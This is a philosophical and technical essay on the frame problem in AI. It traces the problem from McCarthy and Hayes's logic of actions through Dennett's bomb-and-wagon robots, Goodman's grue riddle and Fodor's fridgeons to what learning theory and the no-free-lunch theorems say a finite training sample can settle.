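# The frame problem in learning systems: why a finite training sample cannot settle every future case

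## What the frame problem is

The frame problem is a difficulty in artificial intelligence that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They were working on machines that would store knowledge as sentences of mathematical logic and choose actions by deducing their effects. The designer of such a system can easily state what an action changes, but must also account for everything it leaves unchanged. When someone lifts a cup, the walls keep their colour and the door stays shut, but the system cannot deduce this unless the designer has written it in or found a general way to imply it.

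From the late 1970s, philosophers borrowed the name for the broader puzzle of how any thinker with a great many beliefs works out which ones are relevant to what it is about to do. Jerry Fodor and Hubert Dreyfus posed its hardest versions. The name also suits a problem about machines that learn. A learning system is given a finite number of examples instead of sentences describing the world, and the problem is how those examples could prepare it for the situations it will eventually meet that none of them covered. The logical problem is the best starting point because it is the most exact of the three and the only one with an agreed solution.

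### The problem in logic

The standard illustration, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, has only two actions, painting an object and moving it. Each action gets an effect axiom, a sentence that states what the action brings about:

- After the action Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After the action Move(x, p), object x is at place p.

An object A starts out red and inside the house. Someone paints it blue, then moves it to the garden. The first axiom implies that A is blue right after the painting, and the second implies that A ends up in the garden. The axioms do not imply that A is still blue when it gets there. A deduction is valid only if its conclusion holds in every world that the premises allow, and neither axiom rules out a world in which moving an object changes its colour.

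Two further sentences, which logicians call frame axioms, close the gap:

- If x has colour c, it still has colour c after Move(x, p).
- If x is at place p, it is still at place p after Paint(x, c).

The first carries the blue through the move. The second lets us deduce that A was still in the house after the painting.

Here the repair takes two sentences. But most actions leave most properties alone, so a world with M actions and N properties needs almost M times N frame axioms. A robot with 100 actions and 500 properties would need close to 50,000 of them, nearly all as trivial as the two above. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett points out that a single axiom saying whatever is blue stays blue would not work as a shortcut, because we want to allow for painting blue things red. Hayes complained, in a remark that *Monotonic solution of the frame problem* quotes at its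 head, that there ought to be some "economical and principled way" of stating what an action changes without listing everything it doesn't.

A designer would like to write down, as a rule of thumb, that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Researchers call this the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express it because classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. McCarthy explains why in *Circumscription* (1980). A proof is a sequence of sentences, each a premise, an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines, so a proof from a small set of premises remains a proof when the set grows.

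The law of inertia must allow new information to overturn earlier conclusions. Suppose we conclude that object A is blue in the garden, then learn that the move dropped it into a pot of green paint. We must withdraw the conclusion. We could write that exception into the frame axiom, but we would also need exceptions for leaving the object in bleach or too near a bonfire, and the list has no natural end. A monotonic logic cannot accommodate a rule with such open-ended exceptions.

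Logicians built systems in which a new fact can cancel an old conclusion. Raymond Reiter proposed one in 1980, and Lifschitz explains it in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* (2015) with an example. Alice is in a room, Bob and Carol are outside, and Bob walks in. Under Reiter's rule, if a person was in the room before, and it is consistent to assume that she is there afterwards, we conclude that she is. We therefore conclude that Alice is still inside. A corresponding rule for people outside lets us conclude that Carol is still outside. It does not apply to Bob, because his staying outside would contradict the effect axiom for entering.

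It took researchers years to make such rules work correctly. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published the Yale shooting problem, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a man named Fred. A logic that only minimizes changes also permits a second history, in which the gun becomes unloaded for no reason during the wait and Fred survives.

One solution stays within classical logic. In place of a sentence for every pair of action and property, Reiter's version of 1991 has one sentence for each property, a successor state axiom. For colour it would be:

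- Object x has colour c after action a if and only if a is Paint(x, c), or x already had colour c and a is not the painting of x in a different colour.

In the example, the first half of the condition makes A blue after Paint(A, Blue). The next action, Move(A, Garden), does not paint anything, so the second half applies and A stays blue. The same sentence covers every other action that leaves colour alone, including any the designer adds later, so a world with N properties needs N such sentences instead of nearly M times N. This depends on the words "only if", which amount to a claim that painting is the only way to change a colour.

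Given such solutions, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges the technical problem "more-or-less solved", which seems right for the problem that McCarthy and Hayes posed. Lifschitz recounts how Reiter's older default rule, after years under suspicion, also became a basis for practical logic-programming software. But somebody still has to know everything that can change a colour before writing "only if", and could overlook something like the pot of paint. *Monotonic solution of the frame problem*, which works in the same classical spirit, identifies this as the ultimate limitation of its approach, since there may be no uniform strategy for deciding what can affect what in a given domain. Its abstract adds that probabilistic methods look promising here.

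### What nobody can list

People often confuse the frame problem with two related problems that have the same origin. The qualification problem concerns the conditions under which an action works at all, and the ramification problem concerns the action's indirect effects.

McCarthy's example of the first is a rowboat. You can use one to cross a river if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and fit each other. It is easy to think of more conditions, and each one makes the rule harder to apply. Yet McCarthy remarks that anyone will still be able to think of requirements the rule leaves out, so nobody knows how to complete it.

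McCarthy makes the point again with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. When asked what bridge, he replies that nothing in the puzzle rules one out. When bridges are ruled out, he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When told the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. Nothing he says contradicts the puzzle, but everyone else can see that he has missed its point.

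McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a formal rule for jumping to conclusions. We state that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, then conjecture that the only things preventing it are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. If the facts don't imply a broken oar or any other obstacle, we conclude that the boat can cross. If we then learn of a leak, we withdraw that conclusion. McCarthy acknowledges that the conclusion is correct only if we have taken all the relevant facts into account. The rule works as a rule of inference in puzzles, where by convention nothing exists beyond what the puzzle-setter mentions or implies, but at a real river it yields only a guess.

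Some of McCarthy's readers thought probability would handle bridges and sea monsters better, since both are improbable. McCarthy replied that people settle on the normal reading of the situation before they consider such possibilities. He argued that they usually never set up the sample space, the list of possible cases, in which a sea monster would receive a probability.

Ramifications are the further effects of an action. Dennett quotes the ecologist Garrett Hardin's remark that you don't do just one thing. If a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard and a spoon is resting in the cup, the robot has to update its record of where the spoon is as well as the cup. An early shortcut for planning programs, from 1971, was to assume that an action changes only what its definition mentions. Dennett uses a late-night sandwich to show how this fails. He carries the plate to the table, but the definition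 of carrying mentions the plate and not the turkey on it, so the program still records the turkey as being in the kitchen. Dennett warns that each patch to the definition of "carry" or "plate" creates other problems.

### Dennett's three robots

Dennett's essay opens with the best-known illustration of all this. A robot called R1, whose only task is to fend for itself, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb that will soon go off. R1 finds the room and the key, plans to pull out the wagon holding the battery, and does so before the bomb explodes. R1 knew that the bomb was also on the wagon, but it had not worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along with the battery, so its mistake is a clear failure to account for ramifications.

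The designers conclude that the next robot must deduce the side effects of its plans, so they build R1D1 and put it in the same position. It comes up with the same plan and starts deducing its side effects. It has proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels, when the bomb explodes. R1D1 makes no logical error, but it has no way to reach the fact about the bomb before countless true but useless facts.

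So the designers teach a third robot, R2D1, to identify irrelevant implications and ignore them. They find it sitting outside the room, doing nothing. When they shout at it to act, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has judged irrelevant. The bomb goes off again. R2D1 has to derive and inspect each implication before it can list it as one to ignore, so the sorting saves no work. Dennett writes that the designers need a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows", and ignores the right things.

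Only R1's failure is close to the problem McCarthy and Hayes had in mind. Dennett acknowledges this and apologises to them for appropriating their term. He says he is addressing the general problem of planning in real time, which Hayes called "the whole pudding". His fable can't prove that this problem is unsolvable. All three robots reason by explicit deduction from stored sentences, and one could reply that a sensible robot would do something else.

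A machine might deal with the frame problem by learning, but Dennett observes that the AI researchers of his day mostly skipped that step. They installed whatever an adult would know, which he suspects was a dangerous shortcut. Many gave their programs a stock of stereotyped situations, with a normal course of events for each. Dennett describes this as an attempt to solve in advance the frame problems a program is likely to meet. Such programs did well while events matched the stereotypes or variations the designers had expected. Otherwise they could not recover, and behaved like an insect carrying on with a routine that no longer made sense. The designer would then add a provision for the case that had gone wrong, until another case failed. Dennett thinks this would continue until the systems could learn a good deal from their own errors without a designer's help.

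### From axioms to examples

With learning, a designer no longer has to write the provisions, but the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's diagnosis of the frame problem in *Problems, Problems* (1993) suggests that the difficulty may remain. His paper is a short commentary on hand-written symbol systems and contains no experiments, but its reasoning also applies to learning systems.

On Harnad's view, a frame problem arises whenever new evidence shows that we have overinterpreted a toy program. For example, someone builds a program that encodes facts about a room and draws inferences from them. The inferences match our own, so we begin to describe the program as knowing about the room. Then a new case comes up, and the program behaves as if everything in the room ceased to exist when one left it. Harnad argues that nothing has broken. The program's earlier performance was underdetermined,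 meaning that many different accounts of what it "knew" were compatible with how it handled a small amount of data, and we had been overinterpreting it from the start. He compares this to a single billiard shot. Many theories of how bodies collide will fit one shot, but far fewer will fit the set of all physically possible collisions between two bodies.

Harnad makes two claims here. The first is that any new data can expose the system, not only a change caused by an action such as leaving the room. This means the problem is not confined to the logic of actions, and I think any account of learning systems has to accept that. *Underdetermination*, the fact that several incompatible rules fit the same finite evidence, arises no matter who wrote the rules. His second claim is that a true frame problem is a major incoherence and not a minor gap that one more piece of knowledge would fill. This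 distinction is harder to defend, because a single axiom about objects persisting would fix his own example. The failure ruins our confidence in all the other things we had credited the program with, and how much confidence we lose depends on how much we had in the first place.

Harnad doubts the optimistic reply that adding more and more sentences will eliminate all failures except those people are also prone to. He would rather ground a system's symbols in its own perception and action. One can accept his account of the problem without deciding whether grounding would solve it.

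The frame problem for learners is the question of how a system trained on finitely many examples could act rightly in situations that those examples neither contain nor settle. To define "settle" exactly, we need some vocabulary from machine learning.

Suppose R1's designers give up on axioms. They record 10,000 errands in which a robot found a battery on a wagon, and note for each whether pulling the wagon out was the right thing to do. They use 9,000 of these errands to train a new robot. Those 9,000 are the *training sample*, the finite set of examples from which the system learns. Say the errands came from one office building with its own mix of rooms and loads. Statisticians represent that source as a probability distribution, the *training distribution*, which gives each kind of errand a probability of turning up. They assume that each recorded errand is an independent draw from it.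 The designers can observe only these draws, not the distribution itself.

The other 1,000 errands are the *held-out test*. The designers don't use them in training, and afterwards they count how many the robot gets wrong. Because the robot hasn't seen these errands before, it can't do well by memorising answers, so its error rate is a fair estimate of how often it would err on further errands from the same building.

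The *hypothesis class* is the set of rules that the learning method can output. A simple class might contain rules of the form "pull if the load weighs less than w kilograms", one for each value of w. Suppose that in the training sample, the heaviest load that was right to pull weighed 40 kilograms and the lightest that was wrong to pull weighed 60. The rules that fit the sample are then those with w above 40 and no higher than 60. They all give the same answer for a load of 30 kilograms, so the sample settles that case even if it contains no load of exactly that weight. They give different answers for 50 kilograms, so the sample leaves that case open. In general, a sample settles a case, relative to a hypothesis class, when all the rules in the class that fit the sample give the same answer for that case.

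If the wagon carries both the battery and the bomb, and together they weigh 30 kilograms, every rule in the designers' class that fits the sample gives the same answer, which is to pull. The rules agree because the designers left out any rule that mentions what the load consists of, and the robot repeats R1's mistake. The designers then widen the class to include such rules. Two of the rules that now fit the sample are "pull if the load weighs less than 50 kilograms" and "pull if the load weighs less than 50 kilograms and nothing on the wagon is about to explode". If none of the 9,000 errands involved a bomb, both rules fit all of them equally well, so the examples leave the case open and give no reason to prefer the second rule, which would save the robot.

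I will call the bomb a *contingency*, meaning a circumstance that may arise and that changes the right action. It is like McCarthy's missing oar, except that here the gap is in what the designers happened to record. Recording more helps, but twenty contingencies, each present or absent, can combine into more than a million situations, and there are only 9,000 errands.

If none of the 1,000 errands in the held-out test involved a bomb either, the two rules get identical scores, so the test cannot help choose between them. This can happen even if the building sometimes has bombs. If one errand in a million involves a bomb, there is about a 99 per cent chance that none of the 10,000 recorded errands does. A robot that gets every bomb wrong and everything else right then has a true error rate of one in a million, so its perfect test score is a very nearly correct estimate of its average performance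 in that building.

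## Is the frame problem the problem of induction?

The robot trained on 9,000 errands ends up with two rules that fit all of them and no reason to prefer the one that would save it. Philosophers have long known this predicament as the problem of induction, the question of what could justify using past observations to predict what nobody has yet observed. In 1991 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that the frame problem is a case of the problem of induction. If he is right, no notation or program will solve the frame problem until somebody answers the question about induction that David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Hayes, who had described the frame problem with McCarthy in 1969, replied in the same volume that the frame problem is about something else.

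### Fetzer's argument and Hayes's reply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Fetzer's argument, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The problem of induction is to justify some inferences about the future as opposed to others.
2. The frame problem is also to justify some inferences about the future as opposed to others.
3. So the frame problem is an instance of the problem of induction.

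The conclusion follows only if premise 1 means that every problem of this kind counts as a problem of induction. Read that way, premise 1 is close to a definition, and the argument depends on premise 2, which has some support. When we conclude that object A will still be blue in the garden, we are making an inference about the future, and someone could reasonably ask why we prefer it to the inference that moving A there will turn it red.

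Fetzer's (2005) encyclopedia entry, *Frame Problem*, starts from a remark of Bertrand Russell's. The future will not be like the past in every respect, though it will trivially be like the past in some respect, so we need to know which respects. Fetzer thinks we can learn this from laws of nature. If every Ferrari ever made happened to be red, "All Ferraris are red" would be true, but it would not be a law, because anyone could repaint one. If malleability is a permanent property of gold, however, no process can take it away, whereas the price of gold can change overnight. A robot that knew the laws would know that it could count on gold's malleability but not on its price.

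Laws give reliable predictions only if we apply them to a full enough description of the system. Fetzer requires the description to include every property that makes a difference to the outcome, and calls a system closed when its description meets this requirement. An atom of polonium-218 has a half-life of 3.05 minutes, and nothing except the passage of time affects its chance of decaying. We can therefore predict that about half of a large collection will decay in that time. Fetzer concludes that the frame problem is solvable in principle for closed systems that have finitely many relevant properties and whose laws we know.

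That leaves out most of what a robot has to deal with. To know that a system is closed, one has to know that nothing missing from the description matters. McCarthy's rowboat example showed how hard this is, because a rowboat, unlike a polonium atom, can be missing its oars.

According to Fetzer, Hayes replied that the frame problem concerns how to express inferences, not how to justify them. In the case of the painted object, nobody in 1969 doubted that moving it leaves its colour unchanged. Designers were as justified in believing this as anyone ever is, but they still needed thousands of frame axioms. Reiter's successor state axioms later removed the need for most of these, but gave no new reason to believe that colours persist. If the problem had been a lack of justification, Reiter's axioms should not have helped.

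A reasoner can therefore have the correct laws and still lack a manageable way to state them or to draw the conclusions it needs from them. Fetzer suggested encoding laws with *cond*, an instruction in the programming language LISP that tests whether a condition holds and, if it does, returns a result. A program with the law for matches encoded this way will conclude that a match lights when it learns that the match is dry and has been struck in the presence of oxygen. Hayes objected that *cond* supports only this forward step, whereas we can also reason backwards from a match that fails to light and conclude that it was damp, that there was no oxygen, or that nobody struck it properly. Fetzer answered that the forward step is enough for prediction. It is, but a robot may also need to work out why a match failed to light. Fetzer and Hayes both accept the law and disagree about what a reasoner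 can do with it, so evidence for the law would not settle their dispute.

Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, describes a similar failure in Reiter's default logic. Hermann belongs to the Pennsylvania Dutch, a community in the United States whose members speak German. Two rules of thumb apply to him:

- Pennsylvania Dutch speakers tend to be born in Pennsylvania.
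- German speakers tend not to be born in the United States.

Hermann speaks German, and he is Pennsylvania Dutch. People readily conclude that he was probably born in the United States, since he speaks German only because he belongs to this community. Default logic permits that conclusion and the opposite one equally, which Gryz blames on its inability to identify which information is relevant. Someone on Fetzer's side could reply that the theory of induction does offer advice here, which is to reason from the most specific description available, and "Pennsylvania Dutch" is more specific than "German speaker". But a program can't use this advice until somebody finds a way to build it in, which is the kind of work Hayes had in mind.

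The two sides agree on more than it seems. Fetzer admits that even when we know the laws, the problem of representing them remains. Hayes, by Fetzer's account, admits that a solution needs a theory of causation. Fetzer cites Robert Hadley's observation that philosophers tend to count as part of the frame problem anything that a solution to the narrow problem presupposes, which explains how the two sides could agree on this much and still disagree about the conclusion. The narrow solution does presuppose some induction, because whoever writes that an object changes colour *only if* someone paints it must have learned this from experience. But a problem is not an instance of everything its solution presupposes. For example, making a railway timetable requires knowing how fast trains run, but a clerk who knows every speed exactly may still be unable to fit the trains onto one track.

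Premise 2 therefore looks false of the problem that McCarthy and Hayes posed, but it is much closer to the truth for a learning system. Such a system is not given the laws and has to infer them from its examples, and the question at issue is whether those examples favour one prediction over another.

The dispute continued in the electronic journal *Psycoloquy* in 1992 and 1993. The philosopher Jaap van Brakel listed many related frame problems, including the problems of persistence, planning, holism and relevance, and proposed that the frame problem is a special case of the problem of complete description. Fetzer maintained that it is a special case of induction. Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who had edited the 1991 volume together, saw many of these problems as distinct and added several more. Harnad, who summarises the exchange, notes that the way the list of named problems keeps growing itself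 resembles a frame problem.

Van Brakel's proposal has some basis in the original paper, since McCarthy and Hayes defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. But Hayes and Ford raise a good objection in the title of one of their contributions, *Effective Descriptions Need Not Be Complete*. Outside of puzzles, people never have a complete description of a situation, yet they still manage tasks like crossing a river by boat. If solving the frame problem required a complete description, people couldn't solve it either. An account of the frame problem should therefore explain how a very incomplete description can be good enough.

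### Hume's problem and Goodman's riddle

Hume asked what justifies our expectation that the future will resemble the past. Logic doesn't, because we can suppose without contradiction that bread will stop nourishing us tomorrow. Experience doesn't seem to either, because the past success of such expectations supports relying on them tomorrow only if we already assume that the future will resemble the past. Hume concluded that our expectations are habits of mind.

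Some philosophers have tried to solve the problem of induction with formal learning theory, which studies mathematically whether a method of inference would eventually arrive at the truth. In *No answer to Hume*, Howson (2011) argues against one such attempt, by Daniel Steel, and claims that the theory cannot, even in principle, answer Hume's charge that every justification of induction begs the question.

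Hume's doubt applies equally to every prediction, so it gives a robot's designers no reason to build a robot that expects the walls to change colour instead of one that expects them to stay the same. The designers could accept that the robot's predictions have no ultimate justification and program it to assume that the future will resemble the past. Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", from 1954, is a bigger practical problem because it shows that this assumption does not determine what the robot should expect.

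Goodman invented a predicate, *grue*. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, we choose some future time t, which could be the first moment of 2030:

- Before t, a thing is grue if and only if it is green.
- From t onwards, a thing is grue if and only if it is blue.

Suppose that people have examined 1,000 emeralds, all before 2030, and found every one of them green. Each emerald was then also grue when they examined it. Two generalisations now have 1,000 confirming instances each, with no exceptions:

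- All emeralds are always green.
- All emeralds are always grue.

The generalisations "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" agree about every emerald until the end of 2029. On 1 January 2030, the first predicts that emeralds will be green, and the second that they will be blue. Finding more green emeralds before then cannot help us choose between them, because each one is also grue. In learning terms, any hypothesis class that contains both generalisations leaves the colour of emeralds in 2030 open. The sample settles the case if we remove the grue generalisation and any others like it, but the emeralds we have observed give us no reason to remove them.

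Nobody believes that emeralds are grue. The riddle is to explain what is wrong with inferring that they are, when this inference has the same form and rests on the same observations as the one we accept, that they are green.

This version of grue also makes the common sense law of inertia give contradictory predictions. An emerald that stays green through the New Year stops being grue, and one that stays grue turns from green to blue, so the law's prediction depends on which of the two properties we apply it to.

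### Fodor's fridgeons

Jerry Fodor raised the same kind of difficulty about the frame problem in 1987. Researchers defended the law of inertia by observing that most things don't change when somebody performs an action. Painting a chair, for example, leaves most of the contents of a room as they were. Fodor's first objection is that some actions, such as detonating a bomb in the room, change a great deal.

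Fodor's second objection concerns what we count when we say "most things". He defined a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching the fridge on or off therefore changes a property of every particle in the universe. If we allow properties like this one, it is no longer obvious that most actions leave most things unchanged.

The claim that most things stay the same has a definite meaning only after someone has decided which properties to count. For every property that the switch changes, such as being a fridgeon, we could invent two more that it leaves alone, such as being a particle in a universe where Fodor once owned a fridge. Unchanged properties would then outnumber changed ones, but this only makes Fodor's point again, because it shows that we can get whatever majority we like by choosing what to count.

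Hayes was unimpressed by Fodor's handling of the subject in general. Gryz records his remark that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". On the narrow problem, Hayes has a case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Murray Shanahan, who wrote a book on solutions to the frame problem in 1997, for the point that fridgeons are easy to represent. A successor state axiom for them would be:

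- Particle x is a fridgeon after action a if and only if a switches Fodor's fridge on, or x was already a fridgeon and a does not switch the fridge off.

This one sentence covers every particle in the universe. Its length depends on how many kinds of action can cause the change, which is two here, and not on how many objects change. A logician can therefore include fridgeons in a single line, so Fodor's example does not undermine the solution in logic. It still leaves open why we are right to leave such properties out when we say that the world is mostly stable.

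Leaving them out does make a practical difference to a machine that keeps records. Most AI programs of the period used what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, which is to update the records of whatever has changed and leave the rest alone. This saves work as long as few records change at a time. If a robot kept a separate record for each particle of whether it was a fridgeon, it would have to update every one of those records when the fridge was switched off, which would leave it no time for anything else. If it recorded only the state of the fridge, it would have one record to update and could still answer the same questions about fridgeons by working out the answers when needed.

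### Does any reply tell a learner which features to use?

Philosophers have offered several explanations of why we should reason with "green" and not with "grue". A learning system also needs some way of choosing between rules that fit the sample equally well, which machine-learning researchers call its *inductive bias*. Each of the main replies to Goodman amounts to advice about which bias to have, so we can ask whether a designer could follow it.

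Goodman replied that we should prefer entrenched predicates, meaning those people have used more often in past predictions, so we should prefer "green" to "grue". A designer can follow this advice by describing the world to the robot in ordinary human terms. The advice helps less when a learner starts from raw camera data, because nobody has a history of making predictions from whether one dot in an image is brighter than another. Entrenchment also doesn't explain why the predicates people have relied on should be the ones that work, so it leaves Hume's problem of induction open.

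W. V. Quine appealed to natural kinds, groups of things whose similarities matter to how they behave. Green emeralds form such a group, but grue ones do not. Quine thought that people are born with a sense of similarity that roughly matches natural kinds, because creatures whose sense of similarity misled them tended to die young. This plausibly explains why we find "green" natural. But a machine has no such ancestry, so its designers would have to give it a sense of similarity or a way to acquire one. Our own sense of similarity also rests on a finite sample, since evolution shaped it only in the environments our ancestors happened to live in.

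Fetzer proposes to find the right properties by inferring laws as the best explanation of what we observe, then making severe attempts to refute them. Testing works well against many bad generalisations, but not against "all emeralds are grue", because until 2030 any emerald whose colour refuted it would also refute "all emeralds are green". The choice between the two would therefore depend entirely on which is the better explanation, and we would need to know what makes one explanation better than another.

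A common answer is that "green" seems simpler than "grue", whose definition mentions two colours and a date. Goodman anticipated this answer and argued that simplicity depends on the vocabulary we start with. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue before t and green from then on, would find "green" more complicated, because they would have to define it as grue before t and bleen afterwards.

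This objection is weaker than it looks when applied to a machine, because a robot has an actual starting vocabulary in its sensors and program. An ordinary camera can pick out green things without a clock, but it would need one to pick out grue things. So simplicity does give a robot a definite ranking of rules. How good that ranking is depends on who built the robot and what it has to deal with. If a robot learns about maple trees in Vermont from photographs taken between June and August, "maple leaves are green" fits every photograph, and so does "maple leaves are green before October and red from then on". The second rule has the same suspicious form as grue, but it is much closer to the truth. A robot that always rejected such rules would correctly predict that emeralds stay green, but would wrongly predict the same of maple leaves in autumn.

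Even a complete answer to Goodman's riddle would not help the robot with the wagon. Both of its rules set the same weight limit, and one adds a condition about explosives. Neither contains a predicate like grue. People have made predictions about weights and explosions for centuries, so entrenchment gives no reason to favor either rule. Natural kinds don't either, because weight and explosiveness both affect how things behave. Simplicity favors the shorter rule, but a robot that follows it is blown up.

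These replies can remove the absurd rules from a hypothesis class but still leave many sensible ones that conflict with one another. To choose among those, the designer needs some knowledge of wagons and bombs that no general theory of good predicates provides.

### What the frame problem adds

Suppose someone answered both Hume and Goodman, and gave Dennett's second robot, R1D1, every law of nature along with its justification. R1D1 would have everything it needed to infer that the bomb would come out with the battery. But the bomb would go off before R1D1 drew that inference, while it was still proving that the walls keep their colour.

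This delay does not matter for the problem of induction. Norton (2020), in *The Problem of Induction*, treats induction as a matter of logical support between propositions, which does not depend on anyone's mind or beliefs. Evidence therefore supports a conclusion whether or not anyone has thought of it, and however long that would take. By contrast, Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem in terms of systems that have to act, as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" manage to think and act with sensitivity to what is relevant in context.

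The reverse is also possible. A robot could have unlimited time and a list of exactly the facts that matter, including the bomb, the battery and the wagon. If it had never learned that things on a wagon move with the wagon, it still could not predict what pulling the wagon would do. A system can therefore have either problem without the other.

A learning system faces both problems. It faces the problem of induction because a finite record fits incompatible predictions, so something besides the record has to favour one of them. The frame problem adds that the system must select, from everything it could consider, the few facts relevant to its next action, and must finish in time to act, while its own actions keep changing the facts. Learning can do much of this selection in advance. A trained robot that goes by weight decides about the wagon at once and spends no time on the walls. But it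 can be that quick only because it learned what to consider on earlier errands, none of which included a bomb.

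## What learning theory says a finite sample can settle

Designers who cannot list everything that might go wrong could count failures instead. Tenenberg and Weber proposed this around 1990 in *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem*, starting from another of McCarthy's examples. You turn the key in your car and expect it to start. It won't if the battery is dead or somebody has pushed a potato up the tailpipe, and nobody can list every such condition. Tenenberg and Weber suggested that the agent record how often the car starts when it turns the key. If the car starts 95 per cent of the time, all the obstacles together, including those the agent has never heard of, account for the other 5 per cent.

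The same method applies to things that are expected to stay as they are. *Abandoning the Completeness Assumptions* (Tenenberg, 1990) gives the example of a mug in a lounge, which is still there a moment later 90 to 95 per cent of the time. The remaining 5 to 10 per cent accounts for the chance that someone takes it. The agent's confidence can also fall over time, which is hard to achieve with a default rule. If an illegally parked car has a 90 per cent chance of not being towed in any given hour, and the hours are independent, it has an 81 per cent chance of lasting two hours and a 73 per cent chance of lasting three. A default rule that the car stays put, applied every hour, would imply that it is never towed.

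An agent that knows more about its situation can use a figure based on a narrower set of cases. The car might start 95 per cent of the time overall, 70 per cent of the time in cold weather, and 90 per cent of the time in cold weather with extra-strength antifreeze. With a potato in the tailpipe, its chances might be 10 per cent at best, but a twin exhaust could raise them above 80 per cent again. Statisticians call the set of cases behind each figure a reference class. Tenenberg and Weber's agent uses the narrowest class that fits its situation and for which it has a reasonably precise figure.

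The overall figure allows for unknown obstacles, but only as an average. Suppose none of the car's recorded starts involved a potato. If the agent finds one this morning, it has no figure for cars with potatoes and must fall back on 95 per cent. That figure is still almost exactly right as an average over all mornings, but it is badly wrong for this one. Tenenberg and Weber answer a related objection, that no agent can have all the statistics it might want. They point out that an agent can ignore distinctions that make no difference, such as what you had for breakfast when predicting whether your car will start. But the agent has to work out which distinctions those are, using only the same finite record.

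Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of what we can conclude from a sample about cases outside it, and it gives exact answers about the extent of those conclusions.

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose the robot's designers describe each errand by four yes-or-no facts: whether the load is heavy, whether the battery is on the wagon, whether the floor is wet, and whether anything on the wagon is about to explode. That gives 2^4 = 16 possible cases. A rule gives an answer, pull or don't pull, for each of the 16 cases, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible rules.

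The designers find out the right answer for ten of the cases. A rule fits this sample if it gives those ten answers, whatever it gives for the other six, so 2^6 = 64 rules still fit. For each unseen case, 32 of these rules give "pull" and 32 give "don't pull". If the designers learn the answer to an eleventh case, they eliminate half the rules, but the remaining 32 are still evenly split on each of the five cases left.

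If every possible rule is allowed, a sample settles only the cases it contains. The robot could still guess one of the 64 rules, but any of them could be the true one. Its predictions for the six unseen cases are all right only if the rule it picked is true, and they are all wrong under exactly one of the others. Averaged over the 64 possibilities, it gets three of the six cases wrong, the same as it would expect from tossing a coin.

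### Wolpert's theorem

David Wolpert proved general versions of this result in the 1990s, and they became known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, set out a simple form with these assumptions:

- There are finitely many possible cases, and each has a right answer of yes or no.
- The sample leaves out at least one case, and we count a learner's mistakes only on the cases it leaves out.
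- A target function is a complete assignment of right answers to cases. We average over all target functions and give each one the same weight.

Every learning method then has an average error of exactly one half. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's smallest example, a person guesses on each of three mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. The three mornings can turn out in eight ways, and there are 128 methods of guessing each morning's outcome from the earlier ones. Each method makes no mistakes in one of the eight histories, one mistake in three of them, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. A method that always expects the opposite of what happened the day before does as well on average as any other.

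In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) compares cross-validation, which people use in practice, with its opposite, anti-cross-validation. In cross-validation, a designer holds back part of the training data, tries several learning methods on the rest, and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the part held back. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that makes the most. Loosely speaking, anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation for as many target functions as it does worse.

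*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that the cases in the sample are left out because including them would give a learner credit for reproducing its training data. The result also depends on how we score mistakes. It holds when every wrong answer counts equally, but Wolpert (1995) notes that for other scores, such as squared error, some methods have an advantage from the start.

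Most of the argument has been about the equal weights. Giving every target function the same weight amounts to assuming that a fair coin toss decided each right answer. Ten tosses contain no information about the eleventh, so no method can predict it. In a 1995 analysis quoted by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Rao and colleagues describe this assumption as the definition of a random universe "in which learning is impossible".

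Wolpert never claimed that we live in such a universe. He accepted that some methods work better than others in practice, and asked what could formally justify our confidence in them. He had already argued in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that nobody can show by reasoning alone that a rule that fits its training data will do well elsewhere, so anyone who relies on such a rule is assuming something about the physical universe. He therefore put the burden of proof on the user of a method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must also justify the equal weights. I think they are right. Logic alone doesn't rule out a world of coin tosses, but it gives us no reason to think we live in one, or to rate learning methods by how they would do there.

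A weaker theorem holds without any weights. For every learner that goes by data alone, there is a target function on which it does badly while some other learner does well. Given any sample, one possible target function matches the sample but gives the opposite of the learner's answer in every case outside it. The learner is wrong about all of those cases, while a second learner that ignores its data and always outputs this function is right about all of them. The second learner is silly, but its existence shows that the cases were learnable and that the first learner's way of going beyond its data didn't suit them.

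### Bias and what it buys

Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that if a learner keeps every rule consistent with its examples and has no other basis for choosing among them, those rules will split evenly in their predictions on every new case. To generalise, the learner needs an inductive bias, which Mitchell, as quoted by Gordon and desJardins, defines as any basis for choosing "other than strict consistency with the instances". "Bias" here does not imply prejudice or error.

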